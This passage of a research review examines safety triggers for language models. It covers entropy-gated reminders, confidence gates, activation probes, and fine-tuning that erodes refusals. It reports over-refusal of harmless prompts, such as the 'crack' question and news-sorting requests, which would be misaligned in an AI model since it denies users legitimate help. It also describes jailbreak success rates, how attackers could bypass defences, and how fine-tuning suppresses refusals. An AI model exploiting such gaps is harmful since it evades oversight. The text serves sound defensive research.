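4. The model continues from there. When it reaches the end of its thinking, it writes the answer without further checks.

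The reminder is always the same. It begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?", lists fourteen kinds of harm that the model must not help with, and warns that a disclaimer may not be enough. The threshold of 0.5 is far below every average in the table, so SafeRemind intervenes when the model is much more confident than it typically is at the start of a self-questioning paragraph.

### What the reminder achieves and costs

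On HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, the share of safe answers from DeepSeek-R1 7B rose from 45.0% to 90.5%. A version of the model with additional safety training, SafeChain, reached 70.0%. DeepSeek-R1 32B rose from 64.5% to 100%, but AM-Thinking-v1, a 32-billion-parameter model from another developer, rose only from 78.5% to 84.5%.

These scores come from Llama Guard 3, and the fourteen kinds of harm in the reminder closely match that guard model's own categories, so the reasoning model sees something close to the criteria used to score its answers. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the share of answers with a stock refusal phrase, which doesn't depend on Llama Guard, also rose, from 37.5% to 80.5%.

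Kim and colleagues also tested SafeRemind against four automated jailbreak methods on JailbreakBench, and between 88% and 97% of the answers were safe. They created the attack prompts against the model alone, without giving the attacker access to the defence, so the tests don't cover an attacker who knows about the reminder and tells the model to ignore it.

The model got worse mainly at answering harmless questions about sensitive subjects. It refused 19.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 4.4%. One of the questions it avoided was "What kind of drug is crack?" Its reasoning scores fell less, from 88.4% to 86.2% on MATH-500 and from 39.9% to 37.4% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

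A second version of the experiment inserted the reminder into the thinking every time, at a fixed position.

| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Safe answers on JailbreakBench | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MATH-500 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Reminder at low entropy | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |
| Reminder every time | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |

With the gate, the reminder produced ten fewer safe answers per hundred than without it, but the model refused fewer harmless questions and solved more maths problems. LightDefense uses its uncertainty score in much the same way, to limit a correction that would do too much harm if it applied to everything.

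### Whether low entropy is the right moment

A gate that opened at randomly chosen line ends, without using entropy, would also leave many answers alone, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing confident moments and how much comes from inserting the reminder less often.

The nearest test reverses the rule, so that the reminder appears when entropy is above the threshold. Every version inserts at most one reminder.

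| Threshold | Safe answers, reminder below threshold | Safe answers, reminder above threshold | Harmless prompts refused, below | Harmless prompts refused, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 19.2% | 24.4% |
| 1.0 | 94.0% | 86.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 95.0% | 73.0% | 27.6% | 8.8% |
| 2.0 | 96.0% | 57.0% | 28.0% | 4.4% |

Firing below the threshold gave higher safety scores than firing above it at thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The two tied at 0.5, the value that SafeRemind uses. The gap at the higher thresholds arises because more line ends have an entropy below 2.0 than above it, so firing below the threshold inserts the reminder in more answers, and earlier.

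Refusals of harmless prompts rise and fall with the safety score in both directions, as we would expect if the main influence were how readily the gate opens. A fairer comparison uses two versions that refuse about the same number of harmless prompts. Firing below 0.5 gives 90% safe answers and refuses 19.2% of harmless prompts, while firing above 1.0 gives 86% and refuses 18.4%. On 100 harmful requests, the difference in safety is four answers.

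Low entropy may still be a slightly better moment to intervene. At the threshold of 0.5, both directions produce the same safety score, but the low-entropy rule leads to 13 fewer refusals on the 250 harmless prompts. This small advantage comes from one model, and it supports the idea of a committed moment much less strongly than the jump from 45.0% to 90.5% appears to.

### How both results can be true

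The same answer can look uncertain on average and confident at particular tokens. Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens and a mean entropy of 1.161, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, and that the entropy is 0.3 at each of its ten line ends. The other 190 tokens then average about 1.21, hardly more than the overall mean. A gate that fires when mean entropy is above 0.8 would fire because the answer is uncertain as a whole, and a gate that fires when entropy at a line end is below 0.5 would also fire, because the model is confident at those ten tokens.

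The studies also compared different kinds of safe text. In *Safety Instincts* the safe answers were refusals, which are short and follow a few set patterns. The safe paragraphs in a reasoning model's thinking are longer arguments about what is wrong with a request, and there is no reason to expect stock phrases in them. Entropy averaged 1.482 just before a safe paragraph and 1.451 just before a harmful one, so the start of a safe paragraph is, if anything, slightly less predictable, whereas the refusals in *Safety Instincts* were more predictable than the harmful answers.

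A difference of 0.03 is far too small to separate safe thinking from harmful thinking, but SafeRemind uses entropy only to decide when to insert the reminder. The model itself then determines, from the reminder and the request together, whether the request is harmful. With SafeRemind on, DeepSeek-R1 7B refused 82% of the requests in JailbreakBench and none of the problems in MATH-500.

Another experiment supports this account of what the gate and the reminder each do. Kim and colleagues kept the gate but had the model write its own reminder for each request. Safe answers on JailbreakBench dropped from 90% to 68%, because the harmful wording of the request influenced the reminders and made them vague. Reversing the gate at the same threshold did not reduce safe answers.

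This also explains why SafeRemind can work with an unselective trigger. If it fires during a maths problem, it adds an irrelevant paragraph to the model's context, and the model usually carries on. If a gate based on *Safety Instincts* blocked every answer above a threshold, the entropy measurement alone would have to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and users would lose every harmless answer it blocked by mistake.

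Differences between models may also explain some of the disagreement. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tested whether the trend of entropy inside a model, measured about two-thirds of the way through its layers, could identify jailbreak prompts. The trend separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in all three model families. But jailbreaks were associated with a downward trend in Llama and Qwen3 and an upward trend in Gemma, so a detector built for Llama would have the direction reversed on Gemma. The separation was also considerably weaker on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which the paper identifies as the hard cases.

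### Harm that each design misses

A gate that fires on high average entropy misses harmful answers whose average entropy is as low as a refusal's. *Safety Instincts* includes a likely example. Asked for a realistic phishing email, supposedly for a film script, Llama-3.2-3B wrote one about "unusual activity" on an account that the bank would soon suspend. The paper doesn't give the email's entropy, but nearly every phrase in it is standard in phishing emails. Llama-3.2-3B also has the most overlap between harmful answers and refusals of the four models.

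A gate based on the published figures also couldn't act until the model had finished writing, because those figures are averages over complete answers. A running average would let the gate act sooner, but it would need its own thresholds and error rates, because the average of the first ten tokens varies more than the average of two hundred.

LightDefense applies no correction to a harmful prompt if the model's answers to variants of the prompt differ enough. A jailbreak that reliably gets the model to comply could produce answers that vary this much, since there are many more ways to write a harmful answer than to refuse. The uncertainty score would then be high, and the correction would be zero in a case where it is most needed.

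Even when the trigger fires, LightDefense changes only the first three tokens. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which Vicuna, asked for a tutorial on identity theft, said it couldn't assist with such content and then offered a tutorial on how to structure "content about identity theft". They propose monitoring the rest of the answer and backtracking when it turns unsafe. Their main safety measure could easily miss such cases, because it is based on refusal phrases and this answer contains "I cannot".

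For SafeRemind, we can separate misses from weak interventions using the published results. Ten of the 100 answers on JailbreakBench were unsafe when Kim and colleagues allowed one reminder, and three were unsafe when they allowed up to four. Because the software uses greedy decoding and a fixed reminder, allowing more reminders can change an answer only if the gate has already opened once. At least seven of the ten unsafe answers must therefore have contained a reminder that didn't work, and at most three were misses. A reminder could have worked for those seven requests, since inserting it at the fixed position made all 100 answers safe. It probably came at a bad moment, perhaps after the model had already worked out most of the harmful content.

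SafeRemind could miss other requests too. The reminder never appears if the entropy stays at 0.5 or above at every line end, however harmful the thinking is, or if the model thinks without line breaks. The checks also stop when the thinking ends, so SafeRemind would not catch a model that decides to refuse while thinking and then writes a harmful answer anyway.

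## Confident errors that uncertainty checks leave in place

Uncertainty gates ought to work best on factual errors, because a model that lacks an answer often spreads its probability over several candidates, and software can detect this before the answer reaches the user. But a model can also give a nurse the wrong drug dose with a probability of 0.98 on every token. An uncertainty gate then doesn't trigger, and nothing in the wording suggests that she should check the dose.

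In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors in five open models' answers to 22,267 questions from two trivia benchmarks, PopQA and TriviaQA. They tested each model in a base version and a version post-trained to follow instructions. They treated an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95, and they called confident wrong answers "Gate B". In one example, Qwen3-8B answered with a mean probability of 0.995 that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which is by John le Carré.

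The definition also includes answers whose first token had a lower probability. If the first of five tokens has a probability of 0.8 and the other four have a probability of 1, the geometric mean is 0.956, so the answer counts as confident.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share of confident answers, post-trained |
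|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The counts rose 10- to 35-fold, partly because post-trained models are confident more often, whether or not they are right. Mistral-7B gave 2,475 confident answers before post-training and 5,499 after. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, adjust for this. Confidence was a good sign that an answer was correct in the base models, but a much weaker one after post-training.

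### Where the confidence comes from

Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format, which might itself make them more confident, so Huang and colleagues repeated the test without it. Mistral-7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, still far above the base model's 63 in that comparison. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. Their results support a weaker claim, because removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. The size of the increase also varies within the paper, from 35-fold in the main comparison to 10-fold in this one for Qwen3-8B.

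Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers published the model after each stage of training. Answer length barely changed between stages, so it can't explain the differences.

| Training stage | Confident errors | Confident correct answers, as a share of all questions | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 2.82 |
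| Preference training | 621 | 21.3% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 852 | 24.6% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more decisive. Confident correct answers nearly quadrupled, but confident errors rose more than thirteenfold.

Huang and colleagues trace part of this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. The loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has widened the gap between the two answers, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The slope of the loss, −βσ(−βΔ), shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even when the model has no knowledge that would favour either answer.

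Other studies also link instruction tuning to overconfidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised confidence but changed accuracy little. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models regardless of chat format. Benchmarks may also encourage overconfidence, since most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

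### Five methods and the 97% condition

Huang and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could remove confident errors without retraining. They used 4,422 queries from four post-trained models, half with confident errors and half with confident correct answers. An error counted as removed if the model declined to answer, hedged or gave the right answer. The methods were:

- a cautious system prompt, which tells the model to answer "I do not know" if it is unsure;
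- self-correction, in which the model reviews its first answer in a second turn;
- voting, which samples several answers and withholds the result if too few agree;
- layer-contrastive decoding, which subtracts an intermediate layer's token scores from the final layer's, to favour what the last layers add;
- an entropy threshold, above which the system withholds the answer.

Each method had to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, because otherwise a system that answers nothing would win. Self-correction came close to answering nothing on one Tülu 3 model, where it removed 99.5% of the errors but kept only 1.9% of the correct answers. The cautious prompt removed 74.8% of Qwen3-8B's errors but kept only 65.2% of its correct answers.

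Among the methods that met the condition, an entropy threshold tuned on half of the data performed best on all four models. The table compares it with an untuned threshold that did not meet the condition.

| Model | Errors removed with no method applied | Errors removed, tuned threshold | Errors removed, untuned threshold | Correct answers kept, untuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 8.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
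| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 7.7% | 28.2% | 88.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 7.4% | 60.1% | 67.1% |
| Tülu 3 (after preference training) | 0.5% | 4.8% | 65.1% | 53.5% |

The first column is a control in which the model answered again. On Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, more than a third of the apparent benefit appeared without any intervention. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-3-8B, layer-contrastive decoding had the best result, also 8.3%. That comparison also includes the cautious prompt and self-correction, although both failed the condition because they kept only 65.2% and 81.4% of the correct answers, respectively.

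A looser condition would let a gate remove between 28% and 65% of the confident errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many correct answers it would also remove. The test understates this loss because it has equal numbers of correct answers and errors. In the full set of questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 4,996 confident correct answers and 596 confident errors. If the rates in the table hold there, the untuned threshold would remove about 358 errors and 1,644 correct answers, or 4.6 correct answers for each error. For Mistral-7B, the ratio would be 1.2.

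A hospital might accept either ratio, because a nurse who gets no answer can look up the dose, whereas a wrong dose can injure a patient. In a general-purpose assistant, where most mistakes do little harm, losing a third of the confident correct answers would make the product much worse.

Even these ratios are too favourable, because the condition protects only *confident* correct answers. Mistral-7B gave another 5,125 correct answers with a mean probability below 0.95. The 97% figure excludes these answers, which an entropy gate would tend to withhold first.

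Because the methods achieved little under their condition, Huang and colleagues changed the training. Their version of DPO stops lowering the loss once the gap reaches a cap, which is set lower when the original model was unsure. After eight passes through the training data, the model made 1,559 confident errors, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 from standard DPO. But it had made 1,615 before either kind of training, so the cap mostly prevented new errors rather than removing old ones. After one pass, as in most of their other experiments, the advantage over standard DPO was 2.4%.

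### Average detection and detection among confident errors

Other work suggests that confidence is a much better signal. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured it at a single position, the first token that carries part of the answer. They rescale the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens there to add up to 1, calculate their entropy H, and define confidence as 1 − H / ln 100. An entropy of 0.39 nats gives a confidence of 0.92, and 2.65 nats gives 0.42.

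The usual measure for such a signal is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error looks less certain than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Across three post-trained models and 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, first-token confidence averaged 0.820 (range 0.727 to 0.895). Sampling ten more answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning averaged 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six comparisons, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that first-token confidence matches the sampling method.

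These are the same benchmarks on which Huang and colleagues found entropy nearly useless, and two of the models overlap. The results are compatible because the two studies scored different sets of answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, distributed as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Unsure | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 120 | 480 |
| **Wrong** | 320 | 80 |

Suppose also that the signal separates the two columns but carries no information within either. A random error then looks less certain than a random correct answer with probability 0.64. The two fall in the same column with probability 0.32, and there the signal ranks them no better than chance. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, close to the average for first-token confidence. A gate that fires on the unsure column would catch 80% of the errors but none of the 80 confident ones, and within the confident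 column the AUROC is 0.5.

Real signals do slightly better than that. When Huang and colleagues compared 500 confident errors with 500 confident correct answers, the entropy of the output distribution scored 0.686 on Mistral-7B and 0.732 on Qwen3-8B. Even when the leading token has over 0.95 of the probability, how the rest is divided carries some information. But a threshold that caught 95% of Mistral's confident errors would also flag 85% of its confident correct answers. Gabriel and Wang say they don't expect their signal to identify high-confidence falsehoods reliably.

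Voting did worst, with 0.535 and 0.516. The model repeated about 70% of its confident errors when it answered again at a temperature of 0.7, so the wrong answer usually won the vote. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of error directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They separated errors whose meaning stayed the same across 15 extra samples from errors that varied, and ran the same detectors on both groups.

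| Detector | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe, combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for giving consistent samples, which is what semantic entropy measures. The fall in the other rows is more informative, because it shows that errors that look certain on one measure tend to be harder to detect on others. Larger models don't solve the problem either, since repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as models grew, even though varying errors became much rarer.

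The last row improves because different models repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

### Reading the activations instead

The probes in that table are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text or token probabilities. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* reports far higher scores for such probes on a different task, which is to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones in 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In a corrupted context, an earlier step already contains a wrong result, such as a number that is one too high or ten times too large, and the model has to continue from there.

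Across four models, one of which also ran in a reasoning mode, the probe's AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.997. The best signal from the output probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. The probe also always scored above 0.91 on kinds of error that were absent from its training. So the activations contain clear evidence of a mistake that the model's confidence does not reflect.

However, the same probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the mistake would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This estimate is imprecise because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, which left few correct answers that a mistake could spoil. Still, an operator who wants to stop wrong doses needs to know whether the answer is wrong, and detecting an error somewhere in the context does not establish that.

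Detecting errors accurately also did little to correct the answers. The probe fired on 96% to 100% of the corrupted problems. In tests of Qwen2.5-3B on 65 of them, adding an instruction to recheck changed no outcomes. Regenerating the suspect step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected 4 wrong answers and made 1 right one wrong.

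The experiment's errors were planted, so it doesn't measure how well a probe detects errors that a model makes by itself with high confidence. Huang and colleagues tested probes on such errors and reached about 0.80 on a DPO-trained Mistral-7B, which is better than entropy achieved among confident answers but far below 0.99. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), which tested models that call external software, entropy outperformed the probe on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.782 to 0.575, when an attack overrode the system prompt. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe scored only slightly higher than a classifier that used eleven features of the written text (0.81 against 0.77 and 0.78).

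### Answers that are accurate and dangerous

None of these experiments includes answers that are both true and harmful. Huang and colleagues' scheme would count such an answer as correct, so the 97% condition would protect it. A factual check meant to catch errors when a nurse asks for a safe dose should not fire when a poisoner asks for a fatal dose and the model answers correctly.

For confident, repeated errors, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends comparing the answer with external evidence. That is sound advice when a nurse needs a correct answer, though models don't always use the evidence. When Huang and colleagues put the correct facts into the prompt, 32% of Mistral-7B's confident errors remained. Better fact-checking would not stop a model from telling a poisoner what dose is fatal, because external evidence would confirm the answer.

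Percentages from the trivia tests, such as the 8.3% figure, also can't be used to estimate how many harmful instructions an entropy gate would stop. The trivia questions call for a name or a date, and the first token nearly determines the answer. Dangerous instructions can run to hundreds of tokens with many equally good wordings, which lowers the average confidence. The same effect appeared in the trivia tests when fine-tuning made one Mistral model answer in full sentences. At the 0.95 threshold, the fine-tuned model made 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for the base model, but at 0.80 it made 1,473, compared with 1,341.

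Confident answers to dangerous questions may also be more likely to be correct, at least for short facts, and this would work against safety. Suppose the 1,000 answers in the hypothetical example above were all replies to dangerous questions. A gate that fires on uncertainty would block 320 of the 400 wrong answers, which might not have worked anyway, and let through 480 of the 600 correct ones.

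## Fine-tuned and specialised models

The gates described so far had thresholds that their designers chose on one model, and that model did not change afterwards. But companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a released model, training it further on their own data so that it answers medical questions, for example, or writes better code. Fine-tuning can break a trigger in two ways.

Fine-tuning may make a model more willing to give harmful answers. Suppose a model gives 40 harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous requests, and a trigger with 80% recall misses 8 of them. If fine-tuning raises the number of harmful answers to 224, the trigger misses about 45 at the same recall.

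Fine-tuning may also shift the signal a gate relies on. Suppose a gate fires when an answer's mean entropy is above 0.8 nats, and harmful answers average 1.16. If training on a narrow set of documents lowers that average to 0.7, most harmful answers will probably fall below the threshold. The operator can't detect this failure from the gate firing less often, because that would also happen if the model had become safer.

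Fine-tuning can also shift signals inside the model. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They looked for the layer and token where removing this direction suppresses refusals and adding it causes them. In a medical version of Llama-2-7b, both had moved. Strengthening the original model's direction at the old layer lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak, from 31% to 20%, while doing the same at the new layer lowered it to 4%. This experiment repaired a model and did not test a trigger for safety interventions, but a probe that still reads the old layer could well lose accuracy for the same reason.

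### How harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model, even on entirely harmless data, can make it comply with harmful requests. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing a rise in harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, the original experiments included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions.

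Newer measurements show that the damage depends heavily on the data and the model. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 22 ordinary datasets and tested 12 of the resulting versions (checkpoints) of each model for safety. The table shows how often some of these checkpoints gave harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
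|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| AG News (sorting news by topic) | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Competition maths | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| ARC (science questions) | 33.8% | 0.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 40.4% | 67.7% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 64.0% | 24.0% |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 85.6% | 70.2% |

Testing on a single benchmark can miss a loss of safety after fine-tuning. On AdvBench, Qwen2-7B looks unharmed by fine-tuning on science questions, but on HEx-PHI the same checkpoint gave harmful answers to 33.7% of requests, up from 4.7%. An operator who tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the old threshold was still adequate.

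One possible reason for the damage is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, an explanation Aliev and colleagues take from earlier work. If so, fine-tuning a model to start answering immediately could weaken its refusals without teaching it anything dangerous.

Harmless data doesn't always have this effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples. When all of them came from AG News, the share of HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe answer rose only from 7% to 8%. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the share reached 93%. Their learning rate was less than a sixth of that used by Aliev and colleagues, which may have helped to preserve the refusals.

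### Fifty safety tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues wanted to find out which words safety training affects most. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model:

1. The instruction-tuned model answers harmful questions, and the researchers keep its safe answers.
2. Both models read each answer token by token and calculate the probability of every possible next token.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, the software subtracts the base model's probability from the instruction-tuned model's.
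4. It averages these differences over all positions and answers, and keeps the 50 tokens with the largest averages.

The top ten tokens include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "can", "or" and the comma. Most of these are common in any English text, so a trigger couldn't use them individually as evidence of a refusal.

To test what the tokens do, the researchers changed the tokens' scores at every step while the base model answered harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. They either added 5 to each score, which multiplies a token's odds relative to tokens whose scores were unchanged by about 148, or made the scores so low that the model could never choose those tokens. As a control, they did the same to random tokens.

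| Change to the scores | Attack success rate, 50 safety tokens | Attack success rate, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raised | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Suppressed | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Raising the scores has a large effect, but it is hard to interpret. A model that strongly favours "I", "cannot" and commas at every step may write refusals, or it may write text too garbled to harm anyone. The reported results don't show whether the answers were still readable. The random tokens are also a weak control if they came from the whole vocabulary, since most would be rare words that stay unlikely even at 148 times their usual odds.

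Suppressing the tokens raised the attack success rate by only 8 points. Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that the safety-trained model depends strongly on these tokens, but they ran the test on the base model, which had little safety behaviour to lose.

The researchers then tracked the probability of the safety tokens during harmful fine-tuning. They trained the instruction-tuned model on school maths problems mixed with harmful examples. With each pass through the data, the model gave the safety tokens lower probability on harmful prompts, and its safety score also fell. This correlation doesn't show that one decline caused the other, because training on harmful answers would lower both.

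Their training method gives better evidence. It penalises the model for moving away from the original model's probabilities on the 50 tokens, and leaves the rest of the vocabulary mostly unconstrained. When the maths training set contained 10% harmful data, the model gave unsafe answers to 94.5% of HarmBench requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.5% after the new method, with almost the same maths accuracy.

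But choosing the right tokens accounts for only part of the reduction in attack success. On AG News, penalising the whole vocabulary left the attack success rate at 73%, and restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69%. Weighting the tokens by importance brought it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came when the original model's target probabilities were no longer based only on a version of the text that included the harmful prompt.

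This decline has an awkward consequence for uncertainty gates. Suppose a reply to a dangerous request can open in only two ways, and fine-tuning gradually moves probability from one to the other (the numbers are invented):

| Stage of fine-tuning | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Top-1 probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Midway | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
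| After | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A gate that fires when top-1 probability is below 0.6 would fire only midway through fine-tuning. It would not fire before fine-tuning, when the model confidently refuses and does no harm, or afterwards, when the model gives a harmful answer with exactly the same confidence. A trigger that tracked the probability of refusal words would at least detect the change.

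### HyperSafe: a safety network for each checkpoint

One remedy is to build a new trigger for each fine-tuned model. Training a separate safety classifier every time would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. The smaller network then decides which prompts the fine-tuned model may answer. For a new checkpoint, HyperSafe works as follows:

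1. The fine-tuned model reads 50 prompts from its own subject.
2. At each layer, the software averages the model's activations after the last token of each prompt. Together, these averages form a fingerprint of the checkpoint.
3. The hypernetwork turns the fingerprint into the weights of a side network with 12 small layers. Setting this up takes less than a minute.
4. When a user sends a prompt, the side network reads the fine-tuned model's activations and produces a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful).
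5. If the score is above 0.5, the system refuses. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as if the side network weren't there.

Each layer of the side network blends two inputs:

input = μ × (the model's activations, compressed) + (1 − μ) × (output of the previous side layer)

The hypernetwork sets μ for each layer, so the side network can rely on different depths of the model in different checkpoints. It adds 3–4% to the parameter count.

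To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues first built ordinary side networks for 18 fine-tuned checkpoints, using harmless prompts from each subject and about 7,000 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset. The hypernetwork learned to reproduce the side networks' weights and to classify prompts correctly. They then tested it on four checkpoints whose fine-tuning data it had not been trained on, and repeated the procedure with two other groups of four. They did this for both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

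Without HyperSafe, the average rate of harmful answers on the 12 unseen checkpoints of each model was between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and benchmark. HyperSafe reduced it to 0.1% or less, and the worst single result was 0.7%. Average accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen2-7B.

The losses in accuracy are also evidence of unnecessary interventions. The fine-tuned model answers every prompt that scores below the threshold unmodified, so apart from random variation, accuracy can fall only when the system refuses. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on AG News dropped from 94.1% to 90.6%, so the system refused at least 3.5% of requests to sort a news article by topic. On Dolly, the score fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. If the refused instructions were no harder than average and each refusal scored zero, the system refused about 9% of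 them. The published tests don't include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as those in XSTest, which the system would probably refuse more often.

### The comparison with a general guard model

Aliev and colleagues argue that a general classifier can miss failures specific to one fine-tuned model. They compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a general classifier with 12 billion parameters. They report 6.5% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.0% for HyperSafe on AdvBench, and 53.6% and 0.1% respectively on BeaverTails.

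These figures measure different things, though the paper labels them all as harmful rates. Without protection, even the least safe LLaMA-3 checkpoint gave harmful answers to only 41.7% of the BeaverTails prompts. Adding a filter can't raise that number, so the 53.6% must be the share of prompts that Llama Guard 4 failed to flag, including those the fine-tuned model would have refused anyway. HyperSafe's 0.1% is the share of prompts that got harmful answers.

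We can put both on the same scale by assuming that the fine-tuned models give harmful answers to the missed prompts as often as to the rest.

| Benchmark | Prompts that Llama Guard 4 missed | Harmful answers, no protection | Harmful answers with Llama Guard 4 (estimate) | Harmful answers with HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 23.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 6.7% | 22.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
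| BeaverTails | 53.6% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0.1% |

HyperSafe still does better, but on the first two benchmarks the gap shrinks to about 1.5 points. Aliev and colleagues consider those two the fairer comparison, because HyperSafe's training used other prompts from BeaverTails.

It is also unclear how much the fingerprint contributes to catching harmful prompts. With 10 prompts instead of 50, the fingerprint was less precise and the system blocked more harmless requests, but it caught harmful ones just as well. A side network made for one checkpoint also worked unchanged on a model trained on the same task with a different method. To measure the benefit of a separate side network for each checkpoint, we would need to compare these networks with a single one that serves all 12 checkpoints of a model.

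The choice of training checkpoints mattered more. When the researchers left out those fine-tuned on general instructions, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. A hypernetwork may therefore fail on a checkpoint that changed in a way its training didn't cover, such as one deliberately trained on harmful answers.

### When the prompt is harmless and the answer is not

HyperSafe scores the prompt, so it can't detect harm that appears only in the answer. Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a function that looks up customers by name. The request is harmless and should score close to 0. If the model writes code that pastes the name directly into a database command, an attacker can type a command instead of a name and read or delete the whole database.

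Models can fail on medical questions in the same way. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* includes the question of whether ice water can stop a seizure. The risk is that the model will say yes, but the question shouldn't be blocked, because the person asking may be about to try ice water and needs to learn that it's dangerous.

Misses of this kind can't show up in HyperSafe's results, because all three benchmarks consist of harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because to stop the insecure function, the system would have to refuse an ordinary programming request, along with thousands of similar ones that the model would have answered safely. Only a check on the answer can distinguish the request that produces insecure code from those answered safely.

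### Harm in specialised subjects

Several recent benchmarks test models fine-tuned for a profession. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese over three turns of conversation. On this benchmark, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and lowered that of the larger Qwen3-32B even more, from 6.40 to 4.85.

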